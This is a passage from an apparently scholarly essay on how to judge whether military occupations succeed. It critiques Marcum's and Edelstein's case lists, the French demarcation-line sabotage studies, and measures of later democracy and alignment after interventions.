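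The strangest case is Berlin, which Marcum enters twice for July 1945 to October 1990. He counts the occupation by the United States, Britain and France as a success and the Soviet occupation as a failure, and in each entry the target is the rival occupier. This describes the contest over the city well enough, but it seems to fit poorly with his own definition, under which an occupier captures territory from a government and then makes demands of that government. Neither side captured its part of Berlin from the other. Because the two sides wanted opposite things, entering the city twice was also almost certain to add one success and one failure to his totals.

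Edelstein makes similar choices without stating a rule. He counts the occupation of Austria after 1945 as two cases, rating the Soviet one a failure and the Western one a success, although all the occupiers left under the same treaty in 1955.

Marcum's method has its largest effect on the entries from the world wars. By a count of his table, 82 of the 137 occupations (60 percent) began during one of the two wars or in the month it ended. Germany alone has 20 entries between 1939 and 1945, and he codes every one except Luxembourg as a failure. Those 19 are nearly a quarter of the 80 failures on his list. We learn much less from them than we would from 19 independent failures, because Germany's defeat would have ended its rule in most of these places however well it had governed them. Likewise, the Soviet Union's eight successes in territories it took in 1944 and 1945 owe a good deal to the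 outcome of the same war.

Marcum partly deals with this problem in his regressions by grouping cases by war and country when he calculates the uncertainty of his estimates. He also repeats the analysis without the double entries for jointly occupied places and gets consistent results. But neither step corrects the study's simple success rate, which gives Crimea under Germany as much weight as Japan under the United States.

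### Dating an occupation and closing the case

Marcum dates an occupation from the end of fighting over the territory, which can come well before the catalogue's end date for the war. The catalogue has Chile at war with Peru and Bolivia until December 1883, but he starts the Chilean occupation of Peru in January 1881, when Chile captured Lima and the Peruvian government collapsed. He treats the Peruvian commanders who fought on in the countryside as insurgents against the occupation. He dates the end of the occupation to October 1883, so a scholar who counted occupations only from the catalogue's end date would have missed it.

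End dates are at least as hard to determine. The United States and Britain formally returned sovereignty to an Iraqi government in June 2004, which by Marcum's rule should have ended the occupation. Edelstein thought the occupation continued in practice, because about 150,000 foreign troops remained. Marcum ends it in December 2008, when the UN mandate for those troops expired. That date may be more realistic, but it fits his rule only if the Iraqi government was not really governing before then.

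Marcum also makes some plain errors. In his table he dates the start of the occupation of Afghanistan to December 2000, ten months before the American invasion, and in his text he dates the end of the occupation of Haiti to 1924, ten years too early. He gives the length of the longest occupation as 708 months, but the longest in his table, Britain's in Egypt, comes to 648. None of these errors changes a verdict, though the wrong dates could affect any analysis of how long occupations last.

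Marcum makes a more important slip in his success rate, which he prints as 41.6 percent although his own counts give 40.3. His regional figures contain a similar mismatch. For Asia he gives 20 occupations and 16.06 percent, but that percentage corresponds to 22 out of 137. For Africa he gives three occupations and 2.92 percent, which corresponds to four out of 137. In both regions the percentage includes unfinished occupations and the count leaves them out. Marcum or his software seems to have counted the three unfinished cases as successes at some stage, because 41.6 percent is 57 out of 137, and 57 is the 54 successes plus those three.

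In June 2014, Marcum listed the occupations of Aksai Chin, Badme and Nagorno-Karabakh as the only unfinished cases. Armenia occupied Nagorno-Karabakh, which Azerbaijan claimed. Azerbaijan retook the last of it in September 2023, so an updated list would have to count that occupation as finished, and almost certainly as a failure.

Leaving unfinished cases out of a success rate is sensible but can bias the result. If occupiers usually leave soon after they get what they want, the occupations still running after several decades will include many that are going badly, and dropping them will make occupation look more successful than it is. The bias runs the other way if occupiers tend to leave when they give up. Edelstein's treatment is harder to defend than leaving out every unfinished case, because he counted the West Bank and Gaza but none of the others.

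### Other lists

A list can also change between publications. Edelstein's grew from 24 occupations in his article to 26 in his 2008 book, which has the same main title. Readers who see a reference to "Edelstein's cases" should therefore check which version the writer used.

Scholars with other questions have produced quite different totals. Simon Collard-Wexler built a cross-country dataset and wrote his Columbia doctoral dissertation on violent resistance to occupation. Columbia University's *Student Bio* puts the number of occupations since 1900 at more than 160. By a count of their tables, Marcum has 108 that began in 1900 or later, and Edelstein's 2004 article has 23, including the unfinished ones. The biography does not give the criteria behind the larger number. But a scholar who studies resistance has less reason to exclude conquerors who claimed the land as their own, since people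 may fight them just as hard. One of Collard-Wexler's case studies is the Baltics, where Marcum excludes the Soviet takeover because annexation followed quickly.

*Concluding Conquest* studies why some occupations end while others endure, using an original dataset of 42 occupations between 1945 and 2014, with 32 variables for each. Marcum lists 33 that began in those years. A success rate leaves out unfinished occupations, but a study of why occupations endure needs them because they are its best examples. Scholars who agree on a definition might therefore need different lists to answer different questions.

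### A checklist for judging a case list

- **Starting point.** Find out where the candidates came from, and whether another scholar could go through the same material and find the same cases.
- **Exclusions.** Look at how the excluded cases turned out. If most of them succeeded, or most of them failed, the rule that removed them has affected the success rate.
- **Entries.** Look for groups of entries that share an occupier, a war and an end date. Twenty entries that all depended on one defeat should not carry the weight of twenty separate tests.
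- **Dates.** Take two or three occupations you know well and check that their dates follow the author's own rule.
- **Arithmetic.** Recount the table, and make sure the author treated every unfinished case the same way.
- **Fit.** Compare the cases with the decision you have in mind. A list made up mostly of European territories from the two world wars may be a poor guide to a small expedition somewhere else.

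## Judging success by low resistance and by what the occupier extracts

Researchers can judge an occupation by the number of attacks on the occupier's troops, or by the amount of money and goods the occupier takes out of the country. They can count these before the occupation ends and without knowing anyone's intentions. Judging an occupation by its goals, in contrast, requires working out what a government wanted, and historians often disagree about that. Both figures are useful evidence of how firmly an occupier holds a territory, but it is easy to read too much into them, because people may stay quiet and go to work under an occupier they detest.

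### What to count as resistance

Attacks are the easiest measure of resistance to collect because armies and police forces record them. But a simple count gives a cut telephone wire the same weight as an ambush that kills thirty soldiers. Counting the occupier's dead avoids this problem, but deaths also depend on the occupier's armour and field hospitals. The number of people in armed groups better reflects how many have decided to fight, but groups in hiding do not publish membership lists, and both sides have reasons to exaggerate.

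Strikes can hurt an occupier more than ambushes do. Chevandier describes how French railway workers slowed traffic in the far north of France from early June 1944, and how a strike that began on 25 August stopped it almost completely. The Germans could not replace the workers with German crews, because French staff in every branch of the railway were unwilling to cooperate with them. A count of ambushes would miss all of this. *Recovering Nonviolent History* argues that histories of struggles against foreign domination also overlook nonviolent resistance, and that even in conflicts remembered for their violence, such as the Vietnamese war against the United States, the fighting served a broader political struggle.

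Simon Collard-Wexler, whose list of occupations since 1900 is longer than Marcum's, took violent resistance as the outcome to explain. His case studies included Afghanistan, Lebanon and Cambodia. This outcome matters because resistance to an occupier can decide a war between states, as Columbia University's summary of the project points out. But a measure based on violence barely distinguishes an occupation that provoked a general strike from one that provoked no resistance.

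Researchers can also count whole campaigns. START, a research consortium that studies terrorism, has announced a project called *Understanding Resilience in Anti-Occupation Resistance Movements*, led by Louis Wasser. His team is updating NAVCO 2.1, a dataset of violent and nonviolent campaigns, and will study those directed against occupiers from the end of the Second World War to 2020. They want to know how far a movement can keep working under repression, and whether its tactics or chain of command make a difference. The announcement gives no findings, but the project would address a weakness of attack counts, which fall whether the occupier has crushed a movement or its members have lost interest. Campaign data still leave out people who resist without joining anything.

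### Turning counts into rates

Whatever the unit, a raw total says little until we divide it by the number of people living under the occupation and by how long it lasted. Here are two invented occupations:

| | Large country | Small country |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 40 million | 2 million |
| Length of occupation | 8 years | 2 years |
| Attacks | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Attacks per million people per year | 12.5 | 250 |
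| Occupying soldiers killed | 6,400 | 40 |
| Soldiers killed per million people per year | 20 | 10 |

The large country had four times as many attacks as the small one, but the small one had twenty times as many per person per year. Measured by deaths, the large country was more resistant, both in total and per person per year.

Dividing losses by the number of soldiers can change the order again. Suppose the occupier kept 200,000 troops in the large country and 2,000 in the small one. Each year it lost four soldiers in every thousand in the large country and ten in every thousand in the small one. A rate per inhabitant better measures how widespread opposition was, while a rate per soldier better measures how dangerous the place was to hold. A study that reports only one should explain why.

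An average over the whole occupation also hides whether resistance rose or fell. An occupation that faced a revolt in its first months and then ten calm years can have the same average as one in which attacks rose steadily until the occupier left. The second occupier was in much more trouble at the end, so a measure of resistance needs at least yearly figures.

### Two territories under one ruler

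Because occupiers differ in many ways, it helps to compare places held by the same one. Japan ruled both Taiwan and Korea until the end of the Second World War and met more nationalist resistance in Korea, though both were colonies rather than occupied territory in the sense used here. To explain the difference, Hechter, Matesan and Hale (2009) argue in *Resistance to alien rule in Taiwan and Korea* that resistance requires both a supply of people who will take part in nationalist collective action and a demand for national self-determination.

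The choice of unit also affects how much resistance a researcher finds. In March 1919 crowds across Korea demonstrated for independence, mostly without weapons, and a researcher who counted only armed attacks would miss them. Counting only "nationalist" resistance could leave out villagers who attack a police post over taxes or land. They are resisting their rulers, but they may have no interest in a national government of their own.

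An occupied territory may be quiet because the supply of resistance has fallen or because demand for it has. The police cut supply if they arrest everyone who might organise a protest, and demand falls if people come to think that the foreign government rules them tolerably well. Researchers record fewer incidents in either case.

### The demarcation line across France

The armistice of June 1940 split France in two. German forces governed the north and the Atlantic coast directly, and a French government at Vichy ran most of the south. Ferwerda and Miller (2014), in *Political Devolution and Resistance to Foreign Rule*, treated the split as a natural experiment, arguing that the exact route of the demarcation line was arbitrary at the local level. Villages just on either side of it should therefore have been much alike, except in who governed them.

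They compared communes, the smallest units of French local government, in four departments: Charente, Cher, Saône-et-Loire and Vienne. They counted the acts of sabotage and armed attacks in each commune and used a regression discontinuity design, which estimates how the number of incidents changes with distance on each side of a boundary and measures the jump at the boundary. Because the result can depend on how far from the line one looks, they tried several bands, from 10 to 25 kilometres. They left out communes that the line ran through because they could not tell which side an attack had happened on.

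They found significantly less resistance where French officials governed, and they attribute this to cooptation. French groups that shared power were less likely to resist, and violence was worse in areas dominated by groups that Vichy had excluded. If they are right, an occupier can reduce resistance by letting local politicians govern.

In *Lines of Demarcation*, Kocher and Monteiro (2016) reject the claim that the demarcation line's route was arbitrary. They cite a meeting three days before the armistice talks at which General Alfred Jodl drew the proposed line on a map for Hitler. He deliberately kept two connections inside the German zone, one running from Belfort across central France to Nantes and the other from Tours through Bordeaux to the Spanish border. Both followed double-track main railways. The Germans relied on these railways to move troops, so the resistance and the Allies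 had good reason to attack them. In the four departments, only 17 percent of communes had a double-track railway, but 78 percent of the sabotage occurred there.

Kocher and Monteiro also sorted Ferwerda and Miller's own sabotage data by railway. For communes within 10 kilometres of the line, the average number of attacks per commune was as follows (the first and last rows follow from the averages and commune totals they print):

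| Communes within 10 km of the line | German side | Vichy side |
|---|---|---|
| All communes | 1.02 | 0.40 |
| Communes with a double-track railway | 2.81 | 2.61 |
| Communes without one | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Share of communes with a double-track railway | 33% | 12% |

Overall, communes on the German side had more than two and a half times as many attacks as those on the other side. But they were also much more likely to have a main railway, and among similar communes most of the difference disappears. Kocher and Monteiro found much the same in their own data on armed attacks against Germans and their collaborators. The German side had more of these attacks in only two of eight comparisons, and neither difference was statistically significant.

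The table shows that the original contrast is weak evidence for cooptation, but the form of government may still have made a difference. Only 71 communes in the table had a double-track railway, and the number of attacks varied widely among them, so the true gap between the two zones could easily be a couple of attacks per commune in either direction.

According to Kocher and Monteiro's summary, Ferwerda and Miller replied in 2015 that local commanders and negotiators had adjusted the line for many small reasons unrelated to railways. They also ran a new test that accounted for the total length of railway track in each commune, counting double-track lines twice, and still found more sabotage on the German side.

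Kocher and Monteiro object that a trunk line across France was worth far more to an army than two branch lines between small towns, so counting its length twice is arbitrary. They also point out that the new test covered only railway sabotage, while the original covered all sabotage. When Ferwerda and Miller calculated attacks per kilometre of multiple-track railway, they found no significant difference between the zones in any band. Kocher and Monteiro have the stronger argument, because the amount of important track is a more sensible denominator than the number of communes for sabotage aimed mostly at railways.

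The timing of the attacks is also a problem, because only 32 of the 686 acts of sabotage with a complete date took place before the Germans abolished the line in early 1943. More than half of the incidents in the original study came after the Allied landings of June 1944. By then resisters could cross the former line freely. Someone who blew up a bridge in the former German zone may have lived a few kilometres away in the former Vichy zone. Ferwerda and Miller answered that resistance groups had local roots and that their theory allowed for some spillover. But if the attackers crossed over because the railway was there, the number of attacks in a village is a poor guide to what its inhabitants thought of their government.

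Even the counts of attacks were less certain than they appear in the statistics. The two teams used the same sources, but their counts of sabotage correlated at 0.89 and their counts of fighting at 0.80, where 1 would be perfect agreement. For example, Kocher and Monteiro counted incidents labelled "combat" as fighting, and Ferwerda and Miller apparently did not. Some place names in the sources did not match any commune, so the researchers had to work out where those attacks had happened. Discrepancies would probably be larger in a comparison of two countries with different archives.

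More generally, *Lines of Demarcation* argues that a natural experiment is only as good as the historical research behind it, because only that research can show how places ended up on one side or the other. In this case, a historian's account of one meeting weakened the finding more than any disagreement over statistical technique did.

Kocher and Monteiro have since built a much larger database from about 160,000 file cards on which a French government committee recorded wartime events, a task that took decades and was completed in 1980. Several dozen research assistants read every card to extract the violent incidents. *Political Violence during the German Occupation of France 1940-44*, a summary of the project, reports a preliminary finding that the prevalence of political extremists of the left and right in each place shaped both German repression and French resistance. Kocher and Monteiro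 connect this with historians' long-held view that much of the violence was part of a war among the French themselves.

If so, a count of attacks in France partly measures a domestic conflict that the occupation made deadlier. The two teams argue over railways but are closer on this point, since Ferwerda and Miller also found more violence where a regime had excluded its political opponents.

### What the occupier takes out

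Germany wanted to keep munitions factories as well as railways on its side of the line. Kocher and Monteiro note that Hitler explicitly wanted to hold Le Creusot, which had France's most important munitions factories. *Paving the road for refugees' return* explains that Germany needed French industry and labour to continue the war against Britain. The unoccupied zone contained about 45 percent of the country's land but only about a third of its workforce. Vichy also had to pay Germany a heavy tribute.

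For an occupier like this, success means getting more out of the country than it costs to hold. This is a goals measure with a single goal, which a researcher can express in money. The best-known study is Peter Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996), which Marcum cites for the view that occupiers secure compliance through coercion. Liberman argues that a ruthless conqueror can profit from a modern industrial country even if its people are hostile. Such a country produces far more than its inhabitants need to survive, which leaves a lot to take. Its people also depend on wages, food deliveries and electricity, all of which an occupier can cut off, so they usually have to keep working, whereas a farmer may be able to hide grain and live on it.

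The most useful figure is the net yield, which is everything the occupier takes, including money, goods and forced labour, minus what it spends on garrisons and on keeping the economy running. The result also depends on whether extraction is measured against current or pre-war output. Suppose a country produced 100 units a year before the war. In the first year of occupation it produces 90, and the occupier takes 30 and spends 6 on its garrison. By the third year output has fallen to 60, and the occupier takes 27 and spends 12. Its net yield has fallen from 24 to 15 percent of pre-war output, even though the share of current output it seizes has risen from 33 to 45 percent, which can look like tighter control.

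Extraction can also create resistance that later makes extraction harder. In History Revealed's *Vichy France*, the historian Shannon Fogg says that some date the turn in French opinion only to 1943, when the government began drafting young men to work in German factories. Many of them joined the resistance instead. A table of that year's yields would count the workers who did go to Germany as a gain. The harm to the occupier from driving others into the resistance would appear later, and only if someone linked it to the draft.

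Attacks can also change how much an occupier needs the local population. Zhukov (2017) studied German-occupied Belarus and found that partisan attacks on German personnel provoked reprisals against civilians, while attacks on railways reduced them. He argues that an army supplied from outside depends less on local people and has less reason to treat them well, and that cutting the railways made the Germans more dependent on them. Two districts with the same number of attacks could therefore have very different amounts of violence against civilians, depending on what the partisans attacked.

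Measuring success by extraction suits only occupiers who came to take resources, and is of very little use to a government that wants a stable and friendly neighbour. It would rate the American occupation of Japan as a loss because the United States sent aid, but Edelstein and Marcum both code that occupation as a success. German rule in France was profitable for Germany and would rate well for as long as French factories kept supplying the German war effort, but Marcum codes it as two failures.

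### Quiet without consent

By early 1943, after more than two and a half years of occupation, the resistance had carried out 32 datable acts of sabotage in the four departments along the demarcation line. More than 650 further acts followed before the liberation was complete. Judged by the early count, German control there looked secure, but an observer could not have told from that count whether people accepted German rule, feared it or were waiting for the Allies.

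Fear and repression are the most obvious alternative explanations for a quiet population. Lawrence (2013), summarising her study of protest in the French empire, *Imperial Rule and the Politics of Nationalism*, says that nationalist movements were neither universal nor easy to organise under a powerful authoritarian state. If that also holds for occupations, some of the harshest will have some of the lowest counts of organised protest.

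Deportation has a similar effect, and it can distort the rate as well as the count. If an occupier deported half the inhabitants of a town of 100,000, including most of the young men, attacks might fall from 40 a year to 10. The annual rate per 100,000 people would then halve, from 40 to 20, even if nobody who remained had become friendlier to the occupier.

People may also comply without consenting, because they see no alternative. Marcum observes that the armies occupying France from 1815 to 1818 deliberately avoided coercive strategies, yet the French government still carried out their costly demands. He quotes the French statesman the Duke of Richelieu, who regretted that France's enemies had the power "to impose their wills upon us". The occupiers had already won the war and captured Paris, so they had little need to threaten anyone, and the French government complied because it knew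 it had lost.

Collaboration is ambiguous for related reasons. A factory manager who fills German orders may admire Germany, or may only want to keep the workforce fed and out of the labour draft. Someone who volunteers for a German military unit has made a much clearer choice. Researchers can partly distinguish support from necessity by counting voluntary acts, such as enlisting or denouncing neighbours, separately from the ordinary work most people had to do.

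Other resistance never appears in records such as police reports. Ryan (2015), in *Everyday Resilience as Resistance*, examines *sumud*, a Palestinian practice of resisting Israeli occupation by adapting to its difficulties and carrying on. She treats it as infrapolitics, meaning political action that people deliberately keep below the level of open confrontation. Her argument is a good reason not to assume that people in uneventful places are content, but it also makes resistance harder to measure. If carrying on with daily life counts as resistance, then almost everyone under an occupation is resisting, and we need other evidence, such as what people say they are doing and why, to distinguish resistance from acceptance.

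A better study would therefore record repression alongside resistance, with yearly figures for arrests, executions, deportations and troops per inhabitant. A low number of attacks in a lightly policed territory is reasonable evidence that people tolerate the occupier, but the same number in a heavily policed territory is not.

Researchers could also look at times when the occupier's control weakened for reasons unrelated to local opinion, such as a garrison leaving for another front. If the territory stayed calm, fear of the soldiers probably wasn't the reason for the earlier calm. France in 1944 is a poor test because German control weakened just as the Allies were landing and helping to organise attacks.

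Low-risk acts of resistance, such as absenteeism, slow work, not paying taxes and circulating banned newspapers, may all increase while attacks stay near zero. Researchers should look for these acts in employer and tax office files as well as police files, and compare the occupier's records with those of resistance groups where both survive.

In ongoing occupations, surveys can offer some protection to people who are afraid to answer. In a list experiment, researchers give half the respondents four harmless statements and the other half the same four plus a fifth, such as "I would like the present authorities to stay." Respondents say only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group agrees with 1.9 statements on average and the second with 2.3, the researchers infer that about 40 percent of people agree with the fifth. The method needs large samples, and frightened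 respondents may still lie. Researchers can also use it only where the occupier lets them ask the question, and the harshest occupiers are the least likely to allow it.

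## Judging success by the country's later alignment

Many occupiers care less about how quiet or profitable a country is under occupation than about what it does after their troops leave. They want it to side with them in world politics, or at least not to attack them, and some want it to have a particular kind of government. An alignment measure judges an occupation by whether the occupier got what it wanted in these respects. The basic facts are easy to find, since treaties, wars and elections are public. Deciding how long to wait before judging is harder, and showing that the occupation caused the result is harder still.

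Few studies that measure alignment are about occupation. Most deal with American nation-building or with foreign-imposed regime change, in which one state forces another's leader out of power but leaves the country formally independent. Both sets of cases include some occupations, but the first also includes short invasions, and the second includes coups after which no foreign army governed the country.

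### Friendship, peace and type of government

Researchers usually measure friendship between states by their alliances and their votes in the United Nations General Assembly. If two states have the same allies, or vote the same way on most resolutions, researchers infer that they have similar interests. But they cannot tell from either record whether a government had a choice. Poland belonged to the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact from 1955 to 1991, and for most of that time it would have scored as a close friend of Moscow, although it had little choice.

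The simplest measure of peace is whether the two states fight each other again. Because wars are rare, researchers also count militarized interstate disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another.

Researchers mostly measure the type of government with two democracy scores. The Polity project rates countries from minus 10 (fully authoritarian) to 10 (fully democratic), and Freedom House rates them from 1 (most free) to 7 (least free). These scores can measure success only if the occupier wanted a democracy. The Soviet Union wanted communist governments in Eastern Europe and got them, but a democracy score would count them all as failures.

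A country can do well on democracy and badly on alignment, or the reverse, as two examples from *Why Nation-Building Fails in Mid-Course After U.S. Intervention* (Pei, Amin and Garz 2004) show. Four years after the United States invaded Panama in 1989, the party that had been the political arm of the old military regime won the presidency on an anti-American platform and was allowed to take office. This was a democratic success that looked like a setback for alignment, though the new government turned out to be pragmatic. In the Dominican Republic, the pro-American Joaquín Balaguer won a clean election after the American intervention of 1965–66. He then won twice more by intimidating his opponents, until the United States made him accept defeat in 1978. For most of that time, the Dominican government was friendly to the United States but not democratic.

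### How often democracy followed

Pei and Kasper (2003), in *Lessons from the Past*, counted how often American nation-building had produced a lasting democracy. From more than 200 American military interventions, they selected 16 that met three conditions. The intervention had to change a regime or save one that would otherwise have collapsed, it had to involve large numbers of ground troops, and Americans had to take part in running the country. They treated a country as democratic if its Polity score was above 3.

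Pei and Kasper assessed 15 cases, leaving out Afghanistan because it was still in progress. Three years after American forces left, five of the 15 were democracies. After ten years only four were (Japan, West Germany, Grenada and Panama), a success rate of about 27 percent. None of the seven countries the United States had run through a dependent local government was a democracy after ten years.

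Grenada is an odd case to include. Polity does not score countries with fewer than half a million people, and Grenada has about 100,000, so it must have been counted as a success on some other basis. When Pei and colleagues repeated the count a year later, they left Grenada out. Of the remaining 14 countries, three stayed democratic, four never became democratic and seven grew more autocratic within a decade. Democracy was most at risk four to six years after the intervention ended, around the second round of elections, when incumbents changed the rules to stay in power. Haiti, for example, transferred the presidency peacefully in 1996, but the former president's allies rigged the legislative elections the following year.

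At least six of the 15 cases were not occupations. Four, including Grenada and Panama, were short interventions that Edelstein leaves off his list. In the other two, South Vietnam and Cambodia, American forces were supporting an existing government. Without these six, nine cases remain, and only Japan and West Germany are successes. The 15 cases also leave out Italy and Austria, which the United States helped to occupy and which were both democracies ten years after their occupations ended.

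A larger RAND study from the same year, *America's Role in Nation-Building* (Dobbins, McGinn and colleagues, 2003), compared seven missions: Germany, Japan, Somalia, Haiti, Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan. It defined nation-building as using military power after a conflict to support a lasting transition to democracy. Its four outcome measures were combat deaths after the conflict, the time until the first elections, the return of refugees and the growth of income per person, none of which shows how democratic a country became. The timing of elections is a poor substitute for a democracy score, and Dobbins and colleagues think holding national elections early in Bosnia probably did harm, because it gave legitimacy to the nationalists responsible for the civil war.

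RAND Review (2005) used ratings from Freedom House and Polity to class four of eight American-led missions as democratic (Germany, Japan, Bosnia and Kosovo) and two as undemocratic (Somalia and Haiti), and left Afghanistan and Iraq undecided. But Bosnia and Kosovo were still under international administration, so their ratings could not show what would happen once outsiders gave up control. In 2018 Freedom House still rated both "partly free". The RAND cases also differ in kind. Five of the original seven are among Edelstein's finished or unfinished occupations, but Haiti was a short intervention and the mission in Somalia began as humanitarian relief.

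Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten studied a much larger set of cases in *Forced to be Free?* (2013). According to Peceny (2014) in *Article Review 26*, their data cover 107 foreign-imposed regime changes, from Austria's removal of the revolutionary government in Naples in 1821 to the overthrow of Saddam Hussein in 2003. The data include regime changes of every kind, such as the coups in Iran in 1953 and Chile in 1973, so most of the evidence does not come from occupations.

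Downes and Monten separated interveners who merely replaced a leader from those who also tried to build democratic institutions. Replacing the leader did little for democracy, even when the intervener was itself a democracy. The results for institution-building depended on the comparison:

- In a simple comparison, countries where the intervener tried to build democratic institutions were significantly more likely to become democratic.
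- The relationship remained strong in a regression on all 6,618 observations in the data.
- It became much weaker when they used matching, which compares each country with others that had similar domestic conditions but no such intervention. It then reached significance only at the 10 percent level, which is looser than the usual 5 percent.

The study gives most weight to its matched comparison and concludes that imposing democracy rarely works unless conditions in the country already favour it. Matching is the right approach, because many of the thousands of observations in the larger regression are not good comparisons. But serious attempts to build institutions are rare, so a weak result may mean only that there are too few cases to detect a moderate effect.

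Peceny also thinks the definition leaves out too much. The data cover only cases in which an outside power removed the leader, so they exclude peace settlements such as the one in Bosnia, as well as El Salvador in the 1980s, where the United States pushed an ally to liberalise. Including these cases might make intervention look better, while including failed attempts, such as American support for rebels in Angola, which are also missing, might make it look worse. He suspects that these omissions roughly cancel out, but says nobody can be sure.

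### Whether peace and friendship followed

Imposed regime change looks more successful when the measure is how long peace lasts. In *Ensuring Peace*, Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008) studied every period of peace that followed a ceasefire in a war between states from 1914 to 2001. They found that peace lasted longer when the victor imposed a new regime at the end of the war, even after accounting for other explanations, such as shifts in the balance of power and the two states' history of conflict. The strength of the ceasefire agreement made almost no difference. The benefit of regime change faded over time if the victor installed a puppet but lasted if it installed a democracy. H-Diplo/ISSF attributes the fading to leadership changes on both sides, after which the two governments' interests diverge.

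The cases in this study are wars, some of which led to occupations. A victor can also impose a government and leave, so we cannot tell from the study whether staying to govern has any added effect on the country's later alignment.

Downes came to a much gloomier conclusion in a later book. Downes (2021), in *Catastrophic Success*, compiled all the regime changes of the past two centuries and found that they made civil war and the violent removal of leaders more likely in the target country. They did not reduce the chance of conflict between the target and the state that had intervened. (A review, Responsible Statecraft's *No way around it, all regime change policies are bound to crash* (2021), goes further and says that conflict between states became more likely.)

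The two findings can both be true. Lo and colleagues studied only pairs of states that had just fought a war, and measured how long they went without another. Downes included regime changes that did not follow a war, and he counted militarized disputes within ten years. A new regime may make a second war less likely without preventing threats and border clashes. Lo and colleagues' comparison is more relevant to a government deciding whether to occupy an enemy it has just defeated, and Downes's results are more relevant to one thinking of overthrowing a neighbour it is not yet fighting.

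In *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, Downes and Lindsey O'Rourke found that regime change damaged relations between the intervening state and its target more often than it improved them. They looked closely at the wars in Congo, where Rwanda helped to put Laurent Kabila in power in 1997. The next year he ordered Rwandan troops out of the country, and within weeks Rwanda was backing a rebellion against him. Downes's book uses the usual measures of friendship, which are how similarly the two states voted in the UN General Assembly and how far their alliances overlapped.

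### How the date changes the verdict

A notice of Downes's book from PRIO, the Peace Research Institute Oslo, describes early success followed by long-term difficulty as typical of imposed regime change. If so, the result of a study will depend on when its author stops watching. The verdicts on four countries changed as follows:

| Country (occupier) | Date | Relations with the former occupier | Government |
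|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea (United States) | Early 1950 | Friendly, but no alliance | New elected government |
| | 1958 | Ally | Authoritarian |
| | 2025 | Ally | Democracy |
| Afghanistan (United States) | 2018 | Partner | Elected, but "not free" |
| | Late 2021 | Hostile | Taliban |
| Iraq (United States and Britain) | Late 2008 | Partner | Elected, but "not free" |
| | 2025 | Partner with close ties to Iran | Elected, but "not free" |
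| Poland (Soviet Union) | 1988 | Ally | Communist |
| | 1999 | Member of a rival alliance, NATO | Democracy |

A measure based on peace would capture almost none of these changes, because none of them came from a war between the occupier and the government it left behind.

The occupation of South Korea seemed at first to have achieved little. American troops left in 1949 without a defence treaty, and the two countries signed one only in October 1953, after fighting a war together. Ten years after the occupation ended, South Korea was an ally but not a democracy, and it did not hold a free presidential election again until 1987. Its institutions have since withstood President Yoon Suk Yeol's declaration of martial law in December 2024. Parliament voted it down within hours, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. Few people would give the American administrators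 of 1948 much credit for how those institutions responded.

In Afghanistan, the verdict on the American intervention changed within weeks. Freedom House gave the country its worst rating, 7, at the start of the intervention and 5.5 in 2018. The 2018 rating still meant "not free", but a study written then could fairly have reported an improvement and a friendly government. After the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, a study could no longer report either one.

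Whether an occupation counts as a success depends partly on the date from which alignment is measured. Afghanistan stayed friendly for well over ten years after an Afghan government took office, but was no longer friendly once American troops had left. Alignment while foreign troops remain may show only that the occupier, or its army, is still in control. But waiting for the last soldier to leave creates other difficulties. Pei and Kasper say they count from the departure of American forces, though those forces have never left Japan or Germany, their two best cases. A strict version of their rule would leave both cases unfinished, so they must have counted from the end of the occupation instead.

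Iraq has neither broken with the United States nor become a dependable ally. In November 2008 the two governments agreed to cooperate closely and to have American troops out by the end of 2011. The troops left, but American forces returned in 2014 at Iraq's request after Islamic State captured Mosul. In January 2020, after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani in Baghdad, Iraq's parliament voted to expel American troops, though the vote was not binding. Iraq held another parliamentary election in November 2025. Edelstein predicted in 2004 that occupations facing both internal and external threats, as in Iraq and Bosnia, would probably fail. Measuring alignment does not settle whether he was right about Iraq, because the result depends on how much weight a researcher gives to elections and to Iranian influence.

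The largest reversal was in Eastern Europe. Marcum's six Soviet occupations there are disputed cases, but ten years after the date he gives for the end of each occupation, the country had a communist government and belonged to the Warsaw Pact. By 2004, all of the six countries' territory was in NATO. The Soviet Union therefore succeeded in all six cases if alignment is measured after ten years, but in none if it is measured after sixty. It had kept these governments in power partly by force, as when it invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, and they fell within months once it was no longer willing to do so in 1989.

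No single time window suits every case. Three years is too short because the most dangerous elections come later, and over forty years Marcum's concern about other causes becomes hard to answer. Ten years is a reasonable compromise, but the satellite states show that a country may still be loyal at that point only because it is forced to be. A study should report the result at several dates and note whether the occupier still had troops in the country on each date.

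### What the occupation contributed

Japan and West Germany count as successes at almost any date since the mid-1950s, whether the measure is friendship, peace or democracy. But both countries feared the Soviet Union and had industrialized long before the Americans arrived. Either fact might explain much of these outcomes.

Edelstein gives the threat a great deal of weight. His 24 cases divide as follows:

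| Threat to the occupied territory | Success | Mixed | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside threat that both sides recognised | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Internal threat | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| No shared outside threat | 1 | 2 | 8 |

All seven cases in the top row date from the end of the Second World War and the start of the Cold War, so anything else those occupations had in common, such as American wealth, would explain the pattern almost as well.

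Differences within Germany provide better evidence. John McCloy, the senior American official in West Germany from 1949 to 1952, recalled that Americans "could do no wrong" in Berlin, where Soviet troops were close by, but met criticism elsewhere in their zone. The same occupier was more popular where the Soviet threat was nearer. This is only one official's memory, but it is what we would expect if fear of the Soviet Union explained much of the Americans' popularity. In Japan, the prime minister Yoshida Shigeru was sceptical of American reforms but grateful to the Americans for keeping Soviet forces out of Hokkaido, the northern island. His gratitude may have been misplaced, since the historian John Dower thinks Stalin had already given up on Japan, but Yoshida's belief in the threat was what mattered for the alliance.

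Fear of the Soviet Union also brought Norway and Turkey into NATO by 1952, though the United States had occupied neither. Japan and Germany might likewise have sought American protection without being occupied, but the comparison is not very close because they had just lost a war against the United States.

Earlier development probably helped as well. Pei and Kasper note that both countries had educated populations, working bureaucracies and some experience of constitutional government. The Americans left most of this in place. In Japan they investigated 2.5 million people with ties to the old regime and removed about 40,000, fewer than 2 percent. After the occupation, many of those removed returned to politics, and they made up 42 percent of the winners in the first parliamentary election. Japanese politics therefore changed less than it appears to have, because part of the older political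 class survived. Japan could also afford its own occupation, and according to a history that Edelstein cites, it paid twice as much for it as it received in American aid.

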